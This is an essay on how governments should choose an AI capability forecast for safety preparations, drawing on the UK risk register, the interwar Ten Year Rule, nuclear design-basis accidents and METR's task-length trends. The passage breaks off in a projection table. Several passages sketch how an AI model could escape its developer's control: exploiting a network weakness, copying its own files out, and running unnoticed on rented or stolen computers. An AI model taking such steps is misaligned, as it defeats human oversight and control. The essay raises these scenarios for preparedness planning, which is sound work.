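# Which AI capability forecast should safety preparations assume?

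## The decision and the disagreement

Safety preparations for artificial intelligence (AI) are what governments and companies set up before an AI system does serious harm, such as secure data centres, testing laboratories, emergency legal powers and teams that know how to respond. They cost money and most take months or years, so whoever orders them has to assume something about what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasts of AI capability, some of them careful, disagree by decades, and some of the boldest come from the companies that build the systems. Choosing which forecast to prepare for is as much a problem of decision-making as of AI, and people who plan for wars and floods have faced versions of it.

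### An emergency office for December 2028

A government might decide in December 2026 how strong its AI emergency office must be in December 2028. Those two years are the lead time, the time a preparation takes to go from decision to working order. Recruits need security clearance, parliament has to debate any power to shut down a data centre, and computers for the testing laboratory must be ordered well ahead.

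"Strong enough" is too vague to be a useful instruction. If the worst threat the office will face is criminals using AI to find software flaws, it needs security engineers and good contacts at the large software firms. If it may face an AI system that does AI research without human help and has escaped its developer's control, it needs the technical means and legal authority to cut that system off within hours, and staff who have practised doing so. The second office costs much more and holds powers that many citizens would rather no office held.

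So the government needs a planning assumption, which is the level of AI capability that a preparation has to cope with at a given date. Even if nobody writes one down, the government will still be making one. If it funds a dozen staff and no shutdown powers, it is assuming that AI in 2028 will be about as manageable as AI in 2026. It will be under-prepared if AI turns out to be more capable than it assumed, and over-prepared if AI turns out to be less capable. The office's response capability is its own ability to deal with a danger, such as by detecting a rogue system or switching it off, and is separate from the AI capability it faces.

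A planning assumption need not match anyone's best forecast. A town may expect next spring's flood to crest at two metres and still build its wall to four. The two metres are the forecast, the four metres are the planning assumption, and the wall is the preparation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats forecasts as one input to a decision, alongside the decision-maker's values, feasible options, constraints and tolerance for risk. Two officials who accept the same forecast can therefore rightly choose different preparations.

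If the government waits for the experts to agree, it is still making a choice, because an office that nobody funds in 2026 will probably not be ready in 2028. Some preparations can wait for a trigger, an observation that planners choose in advance as the signal to start work. But this only helps when the work can be finished in the time between the trigger and when the preparations are needed.

### Two quarrels between developers and critics

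People often speak of "the" disagreement between AI developers and their critics. There are two, and they pull a planner in opposite directions.

One disagreement is about the future. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he called it almost certain by 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord reports both statements in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. Critics see forecasts like these as salesmanship. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls hype "the usual complaint" about AI and recalls that readers accused him of believing the hype in his own 2025 article. But when he scored recent forecasts, he found that most people had expected too little progress.

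As in the flood wall example, a low forecast is compatible with a high planning assumption, so someone who doubts a developer's dates need not favor doing less to prepare. One researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%, and said in the same post that society was "massively underpreparing" for such systems.

The other disagreement is about models that already exist. Developers test new models against danger thresholds and report the results in a system card, a long safety document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For biology, it has separate evaluations for a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. When a developer concludes that a model falls below a threshold, critics can reply that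 nobody has shown this. A test may find no dangerous skill because the model has none, or because the testers wrote poor prompts, stopped too early or gave the model poor tools. The developer can therefore honestly report that it did not find the skill without giving critics the proof of absence they want, which is much harder to supply. Among outside reviewers, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through OpenAI's assessments danger by danger four days after the card appeared.

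The emergency office has a stake in both disputes. The threshold dispute concerns where AI capability stands in December 2026, and the forecasting dispute concerns how far it will advance before the office opens. A planner who believes the developers about the future prepares for more, while one who believes them about thresholds prepares for less. Rules of thumb such as "trust the people who build it" or "discount whatever the companies say" therefore don't give a consistent level of caution. A company can say without contradiction that very powerful systems are near and that its present one is safe, because the first claim is about the coming years and the second is about today.

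### Where forecasters stood in late 2026

The forecasts moved a good deal during 2026, mostly towards earlier dates. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, publicly changed his mind on 13 November. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

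Some of Patel's evidence comes from inside the laboratories. METR, an independent testing organisation, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. The rest of his argument draws on mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions to settling famous open problems in about two years. Ord had objected, in a separate essay, that these systems prove things but show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that AI research hardly needs those abilities, because laboratories want training recipes that produce measurably better models, and AI can find them by searching tirelessly through many small ideas.

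One reader told Patel that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like this picture. Patel (2026) granted much of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agreeing that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. They can both be right, because the essay's claim is about AI research first and other work only later.

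On 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*. They disagreed most about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel's summary puts Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. On the programme, Erdil himself gave 10–20% over the next three years for a slightly narrower event, a loop that runs on improved software alone, with a fixed stock of computing power. His median for full automation is 2040. Still, both men thought that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that either one justified a serious plan.

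Other forecasts were closer to Kokotajlo's. According to Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Even sceptical forecasts have shortened. Ord cites an observation by the policy researcher Helen Toner that "long" forecasts once meant no sign of human-level AI for thirty years, but many of the people who hold them now say ten or twenty.

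Some of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between answers from the same pool of respondents. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This is called deep uncertainty, which means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

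### What "most likely" means

The natural instruction to the emergency office, to prepare for whatever is most likely, is less precise than it sounds because it leads to at least two answers when applied to one man's forecast.

Ord reproduces the probability distribution that Kokotajlo had published by March 2026 for the year in which AI first becomes "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2030. Either could reasonably be called the most likely forecast, meaning a central estimate of future AI capability. They differ because the distribution has a long right tail, since arrival cannot come earlier than today but could come very late. The combined probability of those late years pushes the median past the mode. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance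 that such AI would arrive by the end of 2028.

The median is one example of a quantile, which is the value that an uncertain quantity has a given chance of staying below. If F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by date t, the 10% quantile is the date at which F(t) reaches 0.1, and the median is the 50% quantile, where F(t) = 0.5. Kokotajlo's 10% quantile was 2027 and his 90% quantile was somewhere after 2050. The span between them is his 80% interval, and he gave a 20% chance that the milestone would not arrive within it.

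Another weakness of the mode is that, unlike the median, it depends on the length of the periods being compared. Ord divides the same curve into American presidential terms, which puts 28% of the probability in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% in all later terms combined. The next term is the most likely, even though the most likely single year falls in the current one.

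This confusion has already affected news coverage. *AI 2027* set its scenario around its authors' modal year, and when the AI Futures Project published new numbers, several newspapers reported that the group's forecast had moved much later. In January 2026 the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* pointed out that the reporters had compared an old mode with newer figures of a different kind, some of them medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, so measuring from the 2027 in the title made the change look about a year bigger. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, co-author Lifland says the scenario followed what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

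Ord's practical advice is mainly to hedge, because the probability distribution is wide. He also thinks this width explains part of the first disagreement. One side says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and the other says that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038.

Kokotajlo's curve was soon out of date as a forecast. At the start of April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their medians for the same milestone forward by about a year and a half in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) gave the milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, largely because of METR's findings at Anthropic. An office that had adopted the March median as its planning assumption would have had to reconsider it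 twice within the year.

### A date for a capability, or a capability for a date

All these forecasts estimate when AI will reach a given capability, but the emergency office wants to know what AI will be able to do by a fixed date, December 2028.

The two questions are linked. Provided AI capability does not go backwards, the chance that a given level arrives by a date equals the chance that AI capability on that date is at least that high. But a curve for one milestone fixes only one point of the answer. From Kokotajlo's March curve the office learns that top-expert AI had a little over a quarter of a chance of existing at the end of 2028. It learns nothing about how far short AI would fall in the other cases. For that it needs forecasts for lower milestones too, such as the automated coder, an AI for which the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give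 up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

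For December 2028, the table gives the office three different central estimates from three close colleagues. The median AI capability at that date is beyond an automated coder in Kokotajlo's forecast, almost exactly at that level in Halstead's, and below it in Lifland's.

Quantiles also change ends when the question turns round. Lifland's 10% date for an automated coder is June 2027. An automated coder is therefore his 90% quantile for AI capability in June 2027, since he gives nine chances in ten that AI will still be below that level. A planner who wants to be careful looks for early dates in one kind of forecast and for high capabilities in the other. (All of this treats AI capability as a ladder with one rung above the next. Real systems are uneven, so a government may need a separate ladder for each danger.)

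The wording of a forecasting question affects the answers, though in principle it should not. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers got very different answers depending on whether it asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. An official who takes advice on the 2028 office would therefore do well to ask how likely the relevant milestone is by 2028.

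### Three possible planning assumptions

The government could prepare for the most likely AI capability in December 2028, but it would have to say whether "most likely" means the mode or the median. It could prepare for the worst credible capability, which is the most dangerous level that still passes a stated test of plausibility. Or it could prepare for a range, and buy response capabilities that work across many threats and circumstances within a budget. Defence planners call this capabilities-based planning, as opposed to threat-based planning, which prepares for a few named adversaries and scenarios.

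## The case for preparing for the most likely capabilities

No government can afford an emergency office that can handle every AI capability anyone has imagined. Ten engineers hired to rehearse shutting down a rogue AI system cannot also be helping hospitals fix the software flaws that criminals will probably attack next year. The case for preparing for the central estimate starts with this trade-off. Its better version uses the median rather than the mode, which suits a planner for whom preparing too little is about as bad as preparing too much. The government can then spend its money on dangers that will probably exist, and parliament need not grant drastic powers to deal with unlikely ones.

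A median is also easy to check. If the office records its median forecasts every December for ten measures of AI capability a year ahead, and its forecasters are sound, about five of the ten results should be above the forecast. Eight or more would be above it by luck in only about one year in eighteen, so the office would then have reason to raise its numbers. The test is weaker in practice because the measures tend to rise together, and one fast year can push most of them above the forecast. An estimate of the worst credible capability is much harder to correct. Actual capabilities should almost never reach it, so ten years of staying below it would be consistent with an estimate that is slightly too high or far too high.

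Extreme scenarios also lack a natural stopping point, because any AI disaster an official describes can be made worse by adding a power cut or a second AI system. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies it plans for, had 38 risks in 2020. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) lists 87, not counting linked scenarios. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the committee behind the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that he doubted even the 38 were much guide to where money should go. The academic David Blagden suggested to the same committee that people add items or widen the categories because nobody wants to be proved wrong. Greater openness probably accounts for some of the growth, since the classified version already held about 130 risks in 2019.

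Developers also have a stake in which forecast governments use, because a reputation for building very powerful systems helps them attract investors, customers and staff. A government that plans around a developer's most alarming claim lets an interested party set its budget. Using the median of many forecasts, including some from people with nothing to sell, reduces that influence. Their stake is a reason to check developers' claims against other evidence, but not to discount them by a fixed amount, since Todd found that most people had expected too little progress.

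Finally, false alarms damage credibility. Suppose the office asks for emergency money to prepare for a danger that it correctly gives a 5% chance. Nineteen times out of twenty, the danger will not arrive, and the minister will remember a false alarm. The minister will then be harder to persuade, even if the next danger has a 50% chance.

### Vivid scenarios and doubtful probabilities

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise security planners' shift from probabilities to stories. Planners used to list scenarios, estimate the probability and harm of each, and spend accordingly. Those probabilities are nearly impossible to calculate for conflict involving AI, so many planners turned to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, in which they focus on how bad an event would be and set aside how likely it is.

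Montgomery and Nelson accept that this can help, but they describe several ways it goes wrong. People tend to find a detailed story more likely than a plain one, although adding a detail can never make a story more probable. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. Frightening scenarios can make people ignore probability altogether.

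A few exotic scenarios can also distract planners from a larger number of ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though one was highly unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks led governments to put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental launch more likely. The emergency office could make the same kind of mistake. A power to cut off a data centre within minutes makes sense against an escaped AI system, but it also makes an official more likely to cut off a hospital's computers by accident.

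In their most serious example, Montgomery and Nelson blame the hypervigilance over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction on the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty.

Montgomery and Nelson also fault planners who work with probabilities, because they tend to round small chances down to zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration did not act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons because they considered such a plot highly unlikely. Montgomery and Nelson recommend using both kinds of thinking, with a varied set of scenarios that stays close to existing technology rather than a single forecast.

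The last part of that advice has aged badly. Scenario writers were supposed to avoid assuming, among other things, an early "singularity" or machine-learning methods that did not yet exist. A planner who followed this in 2020 would have struggled to imagine AI settling famous open problems in mathematics within six years.

Montgomery and Nelson also warn about over-precise experts, using the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He once gave a 90% chance that AI on par with humans would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and later called this "complete gibberish". A defender of central estimates can use the same example, because a vaguer warning would not have made a specific claim that Yudkowsky could retract.

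Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that probabilities of AI catastrophe can guide policy at all. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they considered three ways to justify such a number. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, but nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a theory, but nobody has a suitable theory. The third is personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it only makes it look more precise than it is.

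Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work even when a better method exists. But they do not ask governments to prepare for that forecast alone, and in a follow-up guide later that year they stressed that "normal" did not mean predictable. They propose resilience, meaning measures that limit harm and help society recover however AI develops, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

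Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures that only make sense if superintelligence is coming. They argue, for instance, that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They therefore agree with supporters of central estimates about which measures to reject, but they would not rely on those estimates to choose which measures to adopt instead.

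### How Britain ranks its risks

Britain has for years had rules for using likelihood in emergency planning. Officials start that planning from the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public risk register. They use likelihood both to decide which dangers to include in the assessment and to rank them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the Cabinet Office guidance that sets out the entry rules. The guidance evidently predates a 2023 reform. A danger had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead show that someone had the intent and the means to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable. They set a danger aside for later review if it failed these tests, if its effects resembled those of a more likely danger,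 or if they had too little evidence to assess it.

For each danger that passes, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and scores its likelihood and impact from one to five. In the 2026 edition, a likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, from deaths and injuries to damage to the economy or the environment. Officials then place the danger on a grid. Under the older guidance, the most serious dangers were likely to need specific plans, while generic plans could cover the rest.

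The British government uses likelihood to help decide which dangers to plan for, but it plans for a bad version of each rather than the most likely one. The House of Lords committee placed that version somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one, and called the choice a subjective judgement.

The two-year horizon drew sharp criticism. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat, defended it to the committee, saying that officials can describe a risk in finer detail over a shorter period. But Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said that it gives "the wrong answer". A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute pointed out that a risk can go from unlikely to likely very fast, and recommended that officials assess this speed as well as the risk. Lord Clement-Jones, who joined the committee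 hoping to examine dangers from new technologies such as AI, complains in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that official thinking has rarely gone beyond two years.

The government partly conceded the point, and officials now assess non-malicious risks over the next five years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, dates this change to the 2023 register. Officials still assess malicious risks over two years because these can change much more quickly.

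For AI, the 1 in 100,000 floor is probably not the main obstacle. Even Erdil, the more sceptical of the two debaters in November 2026, put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years at 10–20%. Even if only one in 3,000 such explosions ended in disaster, the average yearly risk would still be above the floor.

The other rules leave out more. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the short horizon, the need for a likelihood estimate and the treatment of AI as a "chronic" risk together exclude the hard-to-anticipate events that advanced AI may cause. (They give a two-year horizon for emerging risks in general, but it now applies only to malicious ones.) Chronic risks are slow pressures such as climate change. Since 2023 the UK Government has reserved the main register for sudden emergencies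 and handled chronic risks separately, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a chapter on the use and capability of AI. AI also appears in the main register indirectly, as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, it can speed up cyber attacks and let less skilled attackers carry them out.

These categories fit poorly with a sudden emergency caused by an AI system itself. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials have no series of past cases from which to calculate its likelihood. The test for attacks doesn't help much either, because it depends on a perpetrator's intent and there may be no human perpetrator.

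In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. He replied that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department kept loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So officials have considered these scenarios, but not as part of the ranking that the whole government uses to plan for emergencies.

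The horizon would also be too short for planning the emergency office. When officials assess malicious risks in December 2026, they look ahead to December 2028, when the office opens. So when the government decides how large to make the office, the assessment won't cover any attack the office must deal with in 2029.

The UK Government (2025) has begun to reconsider the method. It promised a review starting in late 2025 and began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to assess the state's response capabilities against a broader set of scenarios.

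### The Ten Year Rule

The best-known warning against planning for a likely future comes from British defence between the world wars. In August 1919, the Cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets as if the British Empire would not fight a great war, or need an expeditionary force for one, for ten years. Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, explains that this was meant to help the chancellor cut spending and balance his budget. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told parliament that month that the government had to pay its debts and pensions and should not cut education, so only armaments could be cut (Engelsberg Ideas, *The fourth arm of defence*).

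Ministers kept the assumption in one form or another until 1928, when Winston Churchill, by then chancellor, persuaded them to make it permanent. From then on, the ten-year period restarted every day until someone formally cancelled the rule.

This small change let planners put off preparations indefinitely. Under the 1919 wording, the earliest war to prepare for was in August 1929, which got closer each year, but the 1928 wording kept it ten years away. If a warship takes four years to build, a planner who expects no war before 1929 has to start building by 1925. Under the 1928 wording, the planner always has six years to spare before building has to start.

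It is hard to isolate how much the rule saved. According to International School History's *The Ten Year Rule*, a teaching resource, defence spending fell from £692 million in 1919–20 to £115 million in 1921–22 and did not rise again until 1934–35. But Britain was demobilising after a world war and would have cut spending steeply anyway. The historian John Ferris also showed in the 1980s that the rule had little effect on the services' policies before 1924. The Treasury used it most between about 1925 and 1932, after the steepest fall in spending.

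What Britain failed to build is a little clearer. As chancellor, Churchill mostly cut programmes the services had proposed and left their existing strength alone, so the planned equipment and units were never created. The army was perhaps in the worst state. In 1931 its head, Sir George Milne, pointed out that ten years earlier the government's military advisers had accepted the risk of falling below even the modest standard of 1914. The chiefs of all three services complained of great deficiencies, and the Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

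Historians now place less blame on the rule, and on Churchill, than they once did. Between 1925 and 1929 he cut defence budgets far less than earlier governments had in the early 1920s, or than his successors did between 1929 and 1932, when the depression was straining the whole budget. Ending the rule did not bring quick rearmament either. An international disarmament conference was still meeting, and rearmament began only in 1934.

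The Treasury continued to hold spending down for years after the rule ended, so it evidently had other reasons to refuse money, though the rule had been a convenient one. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes how Sir Thomas Inskip, in his defence review of 1937–38, accepted the Treasury's argument that defence spending should not exceed what the country could produce, threaten its ability to pay for imports or shake confidence in its finances. Neville Chamberlain had feared that a faster build-up would destroy business confidence, according to Chatham House's *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s* (2026). Gibbs's official history, *Grand Strategy*, tabulates estimated shortfalls in gun production for the army as late as April 1939, seven years after the rule ended.

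### Would an honest estimate have moved in time?

A defender of central estimates can reply that the Ten Year Rule was never a central estimate. The Cabinet wanted savings and adopted an assumption that would produce them. After 1928, the assumption renewed automatically unless someone had it cancelled. An honest forecast would have included a probability, and forecasters would have been responsible for revising it.

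The history supports a good part of this reply. As a forecast, the rule was right for a decade. Britain went to war in September 1939, so "no great war for ten years" was true on every day from August 1919 to the start of September 1929. It was false only during the rule's last two and a half years. Japan attacked Manchuria in that period, which would have given a forecaster who was free to change the number good reason to do so. When officials did revise the forecast, they judged the date well. Peden notes that from 1934 the chiefs of staff planned to be ready for war by 1939, though the money came more slowly.

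But five years were not enough to make up the deficiencies, and Peden traces many of the strategic problems of the later 1930s to the years of cuts. This is a more serious problem for central estimates than a bad forecast would be. When a government plans around a low estimate, experienced staff may leave and suppliers may turn to other work, so if the estimate later rises, the government may need longer to prepare than it would have needed at the start.

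Even honest and frequent revisions help only if the time left after them is at least as long as the lead time. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was 2030, so an official who accepted it could have waited until 2028 to start a two-year preparation. By November, his group thought the same milestone about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. An official who now takes the start of 2028 as the central date should have begun at the start of 2026, before the March forecast existed. A government that followed these forecasts would therefore have started too late, even though the forecasters revised them promptly and in public.

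That calculation depends on whose forecast the government uses and how long the preparation takes. On Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, the same official has more than a decade to spare. A central estimate is a reasonable guide for work that takes weeks, such as updating a contact list or retraining a small team, because the government can catch up if the estimate changes. Building secure data centres or passing new emergency laws takes much longer, so a government that waits for the median to change before starting may run out of time.

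## The case for preparing for the worst credible capabilities

The main reason to prepare for the worst credible capability is that a government caught unprepared may suffer harm it can never reverse. If it builds a strong emergency office and never needs it, it can shrink the office the following year. But a thief who steals the files that make up a dangerous AI model can copy them to servers in several countries, and no amount of later spending will recover every copy. An engineered virus is just as hard to recall once it has spread.

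The argument is strongest for preparations that take a long time, because planners who assume the worst credible capabilities start them before anyone has shown that they are necessary. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to a new model without having established that they were needed.

Voters and historians also tend to judge leaders by the hardest crisis they faced. Chorev and Predd (2025), two RAND researchers, give examples from recent presidencies in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an article for the *Foreign Affairs* website. George W. Bush planned to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back, and Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow before Russia invaded Ukraine. In each case, they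 argue, officials could see many of the underlying trends but had not planned for their "most challenging manifestations" and had to improvise.

Chorev and Predd accept that nobody can know AI's path with certainty, and despite their title, they do not ask anyone to believe that the worst will happen. They address people who doubt AI's prospects as well as enthusiasts. They want officials to work through the hard trade-offs now, because officials could be forced to make those choices this decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. Their three examples prove less than they seem to, though, because they picked only surprises that happened. A fair count would also include the alarming trends that came to nothing and the money governments spent preparing for them.

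Supporters of worst-case planning sometimes add that an office equipped for a strong threat can also handle a weak one, but not the reverse. This is true of a team that can isolate a data centre within an hour, but not when two bad scenarios need opposite remedies. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), from the computer science blog Windows on Theory, sets out this problem. Fear of misuse is a reason to restrict the most powerful models to governments and trusted firms, while fear that a small group will use AI to concentrate power is a reason to spread access widely and make laboratories more open. An office that prepares only for misuse could therefore make a seizure of power easier.

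### How other planners limit the worst case

Planners in several fields routinely prepare for worst cases, and each field has had to decide which disasters to leave out. For its reasonable worst-case scenarios, the UK Government asks for the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Cabinet Office guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry required a "challenging yet plausible" scenario supported by evidence. The current scenario for "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, has half the population falling ill, and officials give it a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that departments and local emergency planners use the scenarios to write response plans and build response capabilities.

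Much depends on how officials interpret "reasonable". In the 2017 public register, the scenario for a new infectious disease other than influenza was that several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had a far more severe scenario for influenza, but the plans they based on it did not suit a coronavirus well.

A nuclear plant must be able to withstand a "design-basis accident" without losing the systems that protect the public. American regulators used to speak of the "maximum credible accident". In the classic example, the largest cooling pipe snaps in two and water pours from both ends. The designers must also assume that one safety component fails at the same moment, and show by calculation that emergency cooling keeps the fuel's metal casing below about 1,200°C. A regulator can check that calculation,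 a large advantage over a vague instruction to be safe.

Two nuclear accidents show how a design basis, the set of events a plant is built to withstand, can mislead the people who rely on it. In 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water leaked out. Operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found that the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected smaller failures, which develop slowly and leave people time to make mistakes. At Fukushima in Japan, the plant's owner had designed its defences for a tsunami of about six metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. The tsunami in March 2011 was about 14 metres high. The owner had a conflict of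 interest, because it decided which tsunamis were credible and would have had to pay for a higher wall.

Armies use the worst case more sparingly. Before an operation, American military intelligence staff describe at least the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Even the most dangerous one has to be feasible with the enemy's forces and time, and has to serve the enemy's aims without requiring sacrifices it would not accept. Commanders commonly build the main plan around the most likely course and keep a reserve, or a separate plan, for the most dangerous.

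The emergency office could copy this by having its daily staff deal with criminals who use AI, and keeping standby contracts and carefully limited legal powers for an escaped AI system. But an intelligence officer can rule out a tank attack if the enemy has no tanks nearby, and nobody can check the AI capabilities of December 2028 in this way. The office therefore needs another way to decide what to rule out.

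### Three tests of "credible"

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, includes a "Take-Off" scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The scenario team did not estimate how likely this was. An official deciding whether the emergency office should plan for it could set a minimum probability, ask for a causal path to it, or extend the fastest observed trend.

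Under a probability floor, an AI capability counts as credible if the chance that it arrives by the target date is above a set figure, such as 10%. Forecasters can agree that a capability meets this test even when their central estimates differ. The median dates that Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland gave in August 2026 for an automated coder were more than two years apart, but the dates by which they gave it a 10% chance of arriving all fell between January and June 2027. With a 10% floor, the office would have to plan for an automated coder by December 2028 whichever of the three forecasters it trusted.

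A minister who wants a small office can game the floor by raising it after seeing the price, or by splitting the danger into less likely pieces. If a rogue-AI emergency has a 20% chance, officials can describe ten versions of it with a 2% chance each, and none will pass a 5% floor. Someone who wants a large office can pick forecasters who give high probabilities to extreme outcomes, and the forecasters' past records will be little help in catching them. For example, if a forecaster gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events and three of them happen, the estimates may have been too low, but events with a true 2% chance would produce three or more about one time in thirteen.

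Whoever proposes a scenario has to name the steps by which today's systems could lead to it. A model might escape, for example, by finding a weakness in its developer's network, copying its own files out, renting or stealing computers, and running on them unnoticed. Officials can then ask which steps researchers have already demonstrated and decide where to put defences, since blocking one step may stop the whole sequence.

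An advocate can game this test by hiding the hard part in a vague step such as "the system acquires resources". A sceptic can keep asking for finer steps, each of which seems to make the story less likely. A sceptic can also insist on a demonstration of the last step, which may be the disaster itself. Some paths are too dangerous to publish, so outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. The test also leaves out any path that nobody has thought of.

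To define the worst credible case, planners can assume that the fastest sustained improvement measured so far will continue until the target date. This doesn't require them to agree on probabilities, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but the results depend heavily on which trend they choose.

### Working the trend test

The best-known trend comes from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled people on each task, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that links a system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a 12-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it usually works several times faster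 than the person.

The Government Office for Science, citing METR, gives a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or about 7.5 doublings at one every 3.1 months. METR's first estimate, from 2025, covered a longer period and was one doubling every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, since 2023.

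If a horizon of 12 hours doubles every *d* months, it reaches 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months. The three rates give these projections from February 2026:

| Doubling time | November 2026 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | 92 hours | 180 hours |
| 4.3 months | 51 hours | 83 hours |
| 7 months | 29 hours | 39 hours |

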